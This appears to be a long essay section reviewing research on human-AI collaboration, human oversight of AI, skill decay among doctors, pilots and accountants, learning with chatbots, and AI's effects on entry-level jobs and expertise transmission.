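In experiments that paired a person with an AI, the AI usually improved the person's results, but the person improved the AI's results only if she was better at the task to begin with. If she was worse, she tended to make the AI's results worse. The experiments varied greatly, and most used simple systems that sorted cases into categories, so there is little reason to expect the same numbers from a team of engineers working with a 2026 model.

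The pattern itself is easier to explain than the exact sizes. Suppose an AI gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a person gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI will be right about most of those:

- If she always gives way, the team scores 90%, and she might as well have stayed at home.
- If she insists on her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, the team's score falls to 80%.
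- If she can somehow tell which disagreements she is right about, the team scores 97%.

So a weaker partner can help a great deal if she knows when she is right. But if the AI improves to 99% accuracy, she is right in only about one disagreement in 43. Even if she always recognized that case, she would raise the pair's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and she would need a lot of patience to keep looking for it.

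In the human-computer chess teams that Kasparov promoted, people had less to add as the programs improved. In 2005, a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov, who described the event in *The New York Review of Books* in 2010, thought they won because they were very good at directing their computers. People could still see things that the programs missed at that time, but those cases later became rarer. The value of the amateurs' skill depended on the computers having weaknesses that a person could find.

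Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in medicine with a more modern system. They asked doctors to diagnose difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained little from a system that outperformed them. Training might fix this, but if it teaches doctors to accept GPT-4's answers, their scores will rise while leaving them little to do.

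Experiments with programmers went out of date even faster. In a trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks on software they knew well when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' mistaken belief may still be relevant, because it suggests that people who say they work well with AI may not be able to tell.

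The mathematicians of November 2026 are a possible exception. Khanna and his co-authors clearly improved a paper whose main ideas came from AI, but they did so by making it simpler, which is an improvement only if people will read it. If the aim had been just a correct algorithm, a machine-checked proof would have been enough.

### How people fail at checking

If AI does the work, it might still need people to catch its mistakes. The evidence on how well they do this is discouraging, and they fail in two opposite ways.

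Some people follow the AI when it is wrong. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience only partly protected them. In another experiment, recruiters assisted by a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters assisted by a deliberately flawed one. This second result is a problem for plans that rely on human oversight, because it suggests that improving an AI can make people less careful about checking its work.

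Others ignore the AI when it is right. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and also treated them as independent of their own opinion, even though both came from the same X-ray. A doctor who sees a suspicious shadow and then learns that the AI has flagged it too has gained less evidence than she thinks.

Laws often assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that required such oversight and concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies asked. He warned that these rules could make a flawed system look safe. Someone who signed the engineering drawings for a bridge only because the law required it would mostly be there to take the blame if the bridge collapsed.

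A reviewer's skill would at least be easy to measure. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a firm hid 20 faults in a year's drawings and the reviewer found only 3, her approval would give little assurance that a drawing was sound. Few firms would want to publish that result, but an insurer might insist on seeing it.

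AI might also help people check AI. One method has two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. In one set of experiments, this raised the judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, but those judges lacked information that the debaters had, and in other settings the gain shrank or vanished. People and models together have also done better than either alone in some controlled experiments, so other fields need not follow the same path as chess.

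People may no longer be able to check some AI work without AI's help. When OpenAI released its October manuscripts, Moshkovitz tried to read its proof of the unique games conjecture. She had worked on the problem for many years and was one of the people best qualified to check the proof. In messages that Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she described the paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. She had to ask Astra, OpenAI's own model, to work out some of the central claims, which it pieced together from passages scattered through the text.

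Even so, she thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. This is the most attractive form of the partnership view, but it depends on people's ideas still being worth carrying out when AI has plenty of its own.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that when he was starting graduate school in 1985, his adviser Michael Sipser asked him to read another mathematician's handwritten proof. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to go through the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing."

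A Lean certificate leaves mathematicians in much the same position. They know that every step is correct but may have no idea why the theorem is true. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the proofs. Fortnow is less troubled, because he also gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs and had to trust that other people had read them. But the people who wrote those proofs could at least have explained the idea in conversation.

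People have started to fill the gap. Later in October, OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain puzzles must take to solve. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible result. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument. OpenAI also arranged for three theorists to verify and study the proof, including two who introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

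In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map. Two mathematicians had proved it in 1976 with a great deal of help from a computer. Thurston thought the proof was controversial less because people doubted it than because they still wanted one that a person could understand.

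If Thurston was right that the goal of mathematics is human understanding, AI cannot achieve it without people. A machine can prove a theorem for someone, but it can't understand the theorem for her, just as nobody else can learn Italian for her. On this view, the mathematicians who simplified the AI's proofs were doing the central part of mathematics.

AI can explain proofs as well as produce them, though. Fortnow already suggests asking it for help when a proof becomes too hard to follow, and he finds that Claude writes up results better than the unreleased OpenAI model that proved them. Mathematicians might end up as extremely advanced students of an AI that also does the research. They would keep much of their skill, which is a real protection against dependence. It is less certain that governments and universities would pay thousands of people to understand what a machine had already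 worked out, because they have usually paid for discoveries.

Outside mathematics, understanding is less often the goal. The residents of a town that orders a bridge want to cross the river, and most have no wish to understand the design. But they benefit from having an engineer who understands it, because the people who wrote the specification may have forgotten something, such as the crowd on market day. That engineer might notice the omission, which merely checking the bridge against the specification would not reveal.

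## Do people lose skills they stop practising?

An engineer who can spot omissions in a bridge's specification may lose that ability if AI designs every bridge. Psychologists have studied how unused skills fade for more than a century. Research on how AI affects people who are already skilled is much newer, and most of the good data come from studies of a single medical procedure.

### How fast unused skills fade

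Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on people who learned a skill with a physical component, such as resuscitating a patient, and tried it again after a period without practice. On average, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for a mixture. For example, if training had raised someone's success rate from 40% to 80%, it would fall to about 60% after 6.5 months without practice.

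Retention varies widely around these averages. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the review, found that people kept real-world skills better than artificial laboratory ones, at least in accuracy. Even occasional practice seemed to help. But important skills can still fade badly. In one study Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

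People usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. An adult who gets back on a bicycle after many years may wobble at first but soon rides smoothly. That is reassuring when there is time to practise, but a patient whose heart has stopped may not survive a rescuer's clumsy first attempt. Quick relearning also makes the loss hard to measure, since a test that averages ten golf putts combines the rusty first putt with nine that benefit from the practice it gave. Tatel thinks this has led researchers to underestimate how much people lose.

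Most creative and technical work is mental, and mental skills may fade faster than physical ones. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles and found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. However, some of those tasks involved memorising nonsense syllables, which is weak evidence of how long a programmer remembers how to program. An engineer with twenty years' experience may also forget more slowly than someone who has just finished a training course.

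Both reviews cover people who stopped using a skill. Many people who work with AI keep using theirs, but less often or with help, so their skills might fade more slowly or in a different way.

### Poland: a sharp drop within months

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

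Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection system for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the days without AI with the three months before the system was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

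That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true drops that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It excludes zero but includes both trivial and very serious losses. The doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths, since they found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and slightly more cancers.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did 82% as many unassisted examinations as in the earlier period. If AI caused the drop, it probably affected how carefully they looked more than what they could see. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

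The patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. In more than a third of cases, they did not know why the patient was being examined.

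The doctors might simply have hurried because they were busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

With AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was more than the 22.4% they found with it off, but less than the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. They may have become less careful even with AI's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards deskilling, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already suffered. But fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain the numbers about as well.

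The drop was also much larger among the women. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more. The women may have had an unusually good few months before AI was introduced and then returned to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* instead warns that the best performers may be at the greatest risk. Regression to the mean could explain why the best performers' rates fell most, but it explains the whole group's decline less well.

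Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that such a drop need not be harmful, because doctors may shift their attention to things the AI does not do, such as checking that they examine every part of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is sensible, but a patient is still worse off if their doctor misses an adenoma on a day without AI.

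### Norway: no clear loss after AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) measuring 5 mm or more.

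The last column of the table compares the final phase with the first. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means doctors found fewer polyps after using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after v before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
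| All (13) | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either group, but this does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A study with this many examinations by experienced doctors would have roughly a nine in ten chance of detecting a six-point drop like the one in Poland, but only a one in three chance of detecting a three-point drop.

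The two studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest. The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69, and its interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with the one for Norway's experienced doctors. If AI had the same true effect in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the experienced Norwegian doctors ever relied on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If the doctors mostly ignored the AI, they could not have lost skill by relying on it. But their detection rates could also have stayed the same if they relied on the AI and looked less carefully, and it found the polyps they missed.

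Experienced doctors can still benefit from AI. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied a device of the same make in US veterans' hospitals. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the device and fell slightly at the others. The benefit did not depend on how long ago the doctors had qualified. Doctors like these would be better subjects for a study of reliance, because the AI clearly helped them.

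The less experienced Norwegian doctors did find more with AI, so they probably used it. However, they were still learning, and their examinations in the final phase took place on average about a year and a half after those in the first. The extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Some also did very few examinations in the final phase, including one who did only 14.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish drop might therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian study could easily have missed a brief dip, because it averaged many examinations done after the doctors stopped using AI.

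A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a hospital where half the rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved over three years anyway, so a small loss of skill could be hidden here too.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese data, the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, perhaps because the AI distracted them with trivial growths. If so, AI could make doctors' work worse while they are using it, without causing a lasting loss of skill.

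Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and concluded that the evidence does not show how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. That seems right for colonoscopy, where this reliance could plausibly make doctors less careful for a while, but a permanent loss of skill remains unproven.

### Giving up sooner

People can perform worse without AI after using it for only a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants. In one, people answered reading-comprehension questions, and a randomly chosen half could ask GPT-5 for help with five of them before losing access for the last three. On those three questions, the people who had lost access got 76% right and skipped 8%, while those who had worked alone throughout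 got 89% right and skipped 1%.

The session lasted about 13 minutes, which is too short for anyone to have forgotten how to read. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes ordinary effort feel harder afterwards. They also think people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they are capable of.

In an experiment with fractions, participants who had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst afterwards. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for those who had never had access. This doesn't establish that hints are safe, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who had access but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the people who had never had access. The AI is unlikely to have improved their skills if they didn't use it, so they probably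 differed from the others from the start.

The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that they score worse. In the largest experiment, the AI group as a whole did not skip significantly more problems than the control group. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might wear off by the next morning or build up over years of use.

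If people are only making less effort, rather than losing skill, a period of work without AI might be enough to restore their performance. That would count against near-total dependence, which requires a loss that people cannot soon reverse.

### Pilots, accountants and drivers

Older kinds of automation provide some evidence about the effects of longer use. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

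This is a bad sign for technical work, where thinking is usually the hard part. An engineer might still use her drawing software perfectly while getting worse at noticing that a load is in the wrong place. But the pilots who kept their minds on the flight while the automation was flying tended to retain the mental skills better. People who follow what AI is doing might therefore keep more of their ability than people who just wait for it to finish.

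Physical skills may fade too. Three of the Polish researchers, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, cite a different aviation study as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

The clearest example of people losing skills they needed for their own work comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. A group of accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

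These accountants are closer to near-total dependence than the Polish doctors, because the software had done the tasks for them for years. While it was working, they had little reason to notice what they had forgotten. But a case study of one group cannot show how common this is, and forgetting some routine tasks is much less serious than forgetting how to do the whole job.

Satellite navigation also lets people stop practising how to find their way. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most in the meantime.

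The heavy GPS users did not report a worse sense of direction to begin with. This makes it less likely that they used GPS more because they navigated poorly, and more likely that GPS caused some of the decline. But 13 people is a very small sample, and they were not randomly assigned to use GPS.

### Worry is not a measurement

Lenharo reports that in a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This worry could affect whether doctors accept AI, but it is not evidence that any of them have lost a skill.

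People often judge their own performance poorly. A doctor whose detection rate falls from 28% to 22% finds adenomas in six fewer patients out of every hundred, and neither she nor those six patients know that anything was missed. In the US veterans' hospitals where detection rose, 40% of the doctors who answered a survey thought the AI had made no difference to their own detection rate. Some of them may have been right, but few people could notice a change of a few percentage points without keeping records.

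*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem among students and staff at a German university. On the most complex of four mathematical problems, 48% of the answers were correct, but people's confidence in their answers was about 35 percentage points higher. The study had only 21 to 36 participants at a time and no comparison group, so it can't show that AI made them overconfident. It does give a reason to distrust surveys that ask people about their own skills, whether or not they report a decline. If most doctors had said that their skills were fine, that would have been weak evidence too.

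### What a decisive study would measure

The Polish researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. This would be much better than comparing one season with the next. But if AI caused a lasting loss of skill, doctors who used it first would still have that loss during their period without AI, which would make the comparison less reliable.

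It would be safer to assign experienced doctors at random to two groups, one using AI in all their work for at least a year and the other working without it. Finding hospitals willing to go without AI should be possible, since some have already decided against it. Zhou reports that her hospital stopped using such a system after a three-month trial showed no improvement in detection.

Both groups would take the same unassisted test at the start, during the year, on the first day without the AI, and several times in the following months. The test could use recorded examinations with adenomas that experts had already identified, so that changes in the patients could not affect the result. Researchers would score the first few cases separately so that relearning did not hide the initial loss. Doctors who recovered within days had probably stopped paying attention, whereas those who took months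 had probably lost a skill.

Researchers would also need to know whether the doctors had relied on the AI. They could occasionally make the AI miss an adenoma in a recorded examination and see whether doctors missed it more often than they did without AI. Recordings cannot test how well a doctor steers the camera, so the study should follow real patients too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 25% with real patients, each group would need about 3,400 examinations, and more after allowing for differences between doctors.

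A similar study of programmers could test Ekrem's claim that people who stop writing code also get worse at reviewing it. Programmers could write a small program without AI and then look for planted bugs in someone else's code. If both abilities declined together, the people supervising AI would need regular practice at writing code, even though nobody needed the code.

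## Do newcomers still become experts?

The doctors, pilots and accountants who may have lost skill to automation had all acquired it first. People who start work now may never acquire it. This failure to learn, called never-skilling, could matter more than deskilling, because an expert who is out of practice can usually relearn a skill quickly, while someone who never had it needs full training and a teacher.

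A profession could also stop producing experts long before anyone suffered from it. Suppose careers last forty years and a profession has equal numbers of members at every age. If nobody joined, it would lose only a quarter of its members in ten years. Everyone left would have at least ten years' experience, so the profession would look more experienced than ever, but it would have no members left after forty years.

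Newcomers are at particular risk because AI tends to take over the tasks they learn from. Junior programmers fix small bugs, and junior bankers check documents and fill in financial models. Employers have needed someone to do this work, and juniors have picked up judgment while doing it, such as a sense of when a figure looks wrong. Once AI does it better and more cheaply, an employer's only reason to give the work to beginners is to train them.

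### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Only the practice differed between classes. Some pupils had their textbook and notes, and others also had an open chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a guided tutor that used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and hold back the answer.

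The scores come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The two AI groups' scores are estimates adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier marks.

| Pupils practised with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who had only books, but 17% lower, or about five percentage points, in the exam an hour later. Pupils with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The tutor is usually described as a success, and it did prevent the harm to exam scores, but its users' gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

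Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used the open chatbot as a "crutch". Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The researchers also tested whether the chatbot had done harm by teaching wrong methods, since it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. On problems where it often made logical errors, its users did much worse during practice but not significantly worse on the matching exam problems. A 2026 model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would remove the errors but make pupils more tempted to rely on it.

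The pupils with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guided tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Neither group could have corrected the problem by judging their own learning.

### Programmers who learned a new tool

Professional programmers may also learn less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

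Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill people would most need to supervise AI's code. This is probably because the typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so even experienced programmers seem to learn less when they run into fewer errors because of AI.

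Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted most of them into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
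| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their mistakes | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who used AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. The other twelve AI users averaged about 33%. The groups are small, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable developers may have asked better questions. Typing out the AI's code by hand did not seem to help, since people who did this scored about the same as people who pasted it.

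The experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers told participants to work as fast as they could with a library they had no need to learn. A developer in a real job would have more reason to understand the library, but might also have a deadline. The temptation to use AI was strong. In an early pilot, 35% of participants in the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.

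There is little long-term evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares how successive cohorts practise for elite-level skill, and finds that newer cohorts practise in a way consistent with AI help. Neither their skill level nor a change of habits among established users explains the difference. But the study does not establish that AI caused the change, let alone that fewer newcomers will reach elite level.

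### Support agents who kept improving when the AI failed

AI can also speed up learning on the job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that read their chats with customers and suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved the most. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after eight to ten.

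Occasional software failures let the researchers check whether the agents were learning or just copying the AI's replies. When the assistant went down, agents who had started using it a month earlier handled chats hardly any faster than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for three months or more were clearly faster than before. Only agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely improved in this way.

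This evidence is encouraging but rough. The assistant's failures were rare and did not happen at random, so the chats that took place during them may have been unusual. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, and an agent can end a chat quickly without solving the problem. Still, if the agents had become dependent on the assistant, they should have slowed down without it.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who could use ordinary chatbots scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a subsequent test without AI. About three quarters of the gain remained a week later. The test had only five questions, so the initial gain amounts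 to a third of a question. Access to AI also led to more cheating on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains only a modest part of the difference.

A trial of management consultants had a less hopeful result. As Shen and Tamkin describe it, AI let consultants without technical training do data science, but their new abilities did not last once they lost access. Wiles and colleagues, who ran the trial, compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which lets its wearer carry more without making them stronger.

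### Why the results differ

The most useful way to compare these experiments is by whether the AI did the part of the work that people were supposed to learn. The Turkish pupils were supposed to learn how to solve problems, but the open chatbot solved problems for them. The American undergraduates were supposed to learn about gene editing, and AI did some of their writing, so they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. This helped them on a test of what they knew about gene editing, but it might have hurt them if the aim had been to learn to write.

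How people used the AI also mattered. Contractor and Reyes separated students who mostly asked AI to explain things from those who mostly had it write the essay. The students who had it write submitted better essays on the first day, but their advantage vanished a week later when they had to write without it. Those who had asked for explanations kept their gains in test scores. This matches the division among the programmers and has the same weakness, because nobody assigned the students to either use. The guided tutor study is better evidence because the researchers decided which pupils got the tutor.

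The support agents seem to be an exception, because those who followed the AI most closely learned most. Each suggested reply was an example of the skill they were trying to acquire. An agent who reads a reply, decides whether to send it and sees how the customer reacts learns much more than a pupil who copies down "x = 4". On average, agents used only about 38% of the suggestions. The assistant also made no suggestions in 30–40% of chats even when it was working, so they kept practising alone.

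Better models may not solve the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference in learning between versions of the model, or between platforms, subjects and lengths of study. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Microsoft, which sells AI tools to schools, warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when neither their design nor the lesson makes students do the thinking.

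Many learners, when left to themselves, let AI give them the answer. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that would help them learn, but adds that no single study can settle how common this is. In medicine, Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of trainee doctors already used AI for work such as clinical decisions and research, while 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it.

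Trainees can also acquire a flawed skill that looks like a real one, which Tsim and colleagues call mis-skilling. In one experiment they describe, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed cases less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right. An experienced doctor might have noticed the mistake, but a beginner has little to compare it with and may later teach it to others.

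All the experiments with good results used AI that answered questions or made suggestions. Agents that complete a whole job leave people much less to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to reduce learning further, because developers who used the chat assistant in their study at least had to work out what to ask. A trainee at a company like StrongDM, where nobody reads the code, would not see the errors.

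### Fewer first jobs

Newcomers can learn on the job only if someone hires them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) summarises the evidence on entry-level hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut their junior staff by 9% relative to other firms but did not cut senior staff. A study of payroll records by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Other studies found fewer entry-level vacancies in exposed office jobs and a similar pattern in the United Kingdom.

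A relative decline measures the change in employment against a comparison group, not the number of jobs lost. If employment in the comparison group grew by 5%, for example, a 16% relative decline would mean that young workers' employment fell by about 12%.

AI is not the only possible cause. American interest rates began to rise sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. When a firm stops hiring for any reason, it soon has fewer juniors, because some get promoted or leave. Software firms are heavily exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Ide notes that both main estimates hold after adjusting for several economic and industry-wide trends. This makes AI a likely part of the explanation, but researchers can only adjust for trends they have measured.

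Other studies cast doubt on a decline in young workers' employment. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages rose for younger American workers as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the data may have been too coarse to show the decline. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young people in administrative jobs and helped those in production jobs. The large Danish study found little effect on earnings. Much of this research covers a period before agents could do a full day's programming, so it may understate AI's current effects.

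Students seem less willing to train in computer science. Enrolment in American programmes fell in 2026, more steeply among graduate students than among undergraduates.

This looks like the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stop training because they expect AI to do the work later. But students could also be reacting to a shortage of jobs today, whatever its cause. Many graduate students in computing at American universities come from abroad, so visa rules may explain part of the larger drop among graduate students. Computer science had also been one of the fastest-growing subjects, and a profession with fewer students can still train plenty of experts if they get real work to practise on.

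### Who learns from whom

Even if every beginner still found a job, fewer might learn from the best people. Ide studies this with a model of the economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks, and a novice who works beside an expert picks up the expert's tacit knowledge and becomes exactly as good.

Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts of different ability, and each expert needs two novices. The best 50 experts can outbid the rest and train everyone. If AI takes over enough routine work that each expert needs only 1.25 novices, the novices all still find jobs, but they are spread across the best 80 experts. Some novices then learn from experts who were previously not good enough to have trainees, and later pass on what they learned.

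In the long run, output in the model grows by this factor in each period:

growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of everyone else. In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces the novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth per period then falls from about 30% to about 10%. At first this is easy to miss, because automation also makes output jump by 68%. Relative to an economy that had not automated, output after t periods is:

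1.68 × 0.84^t

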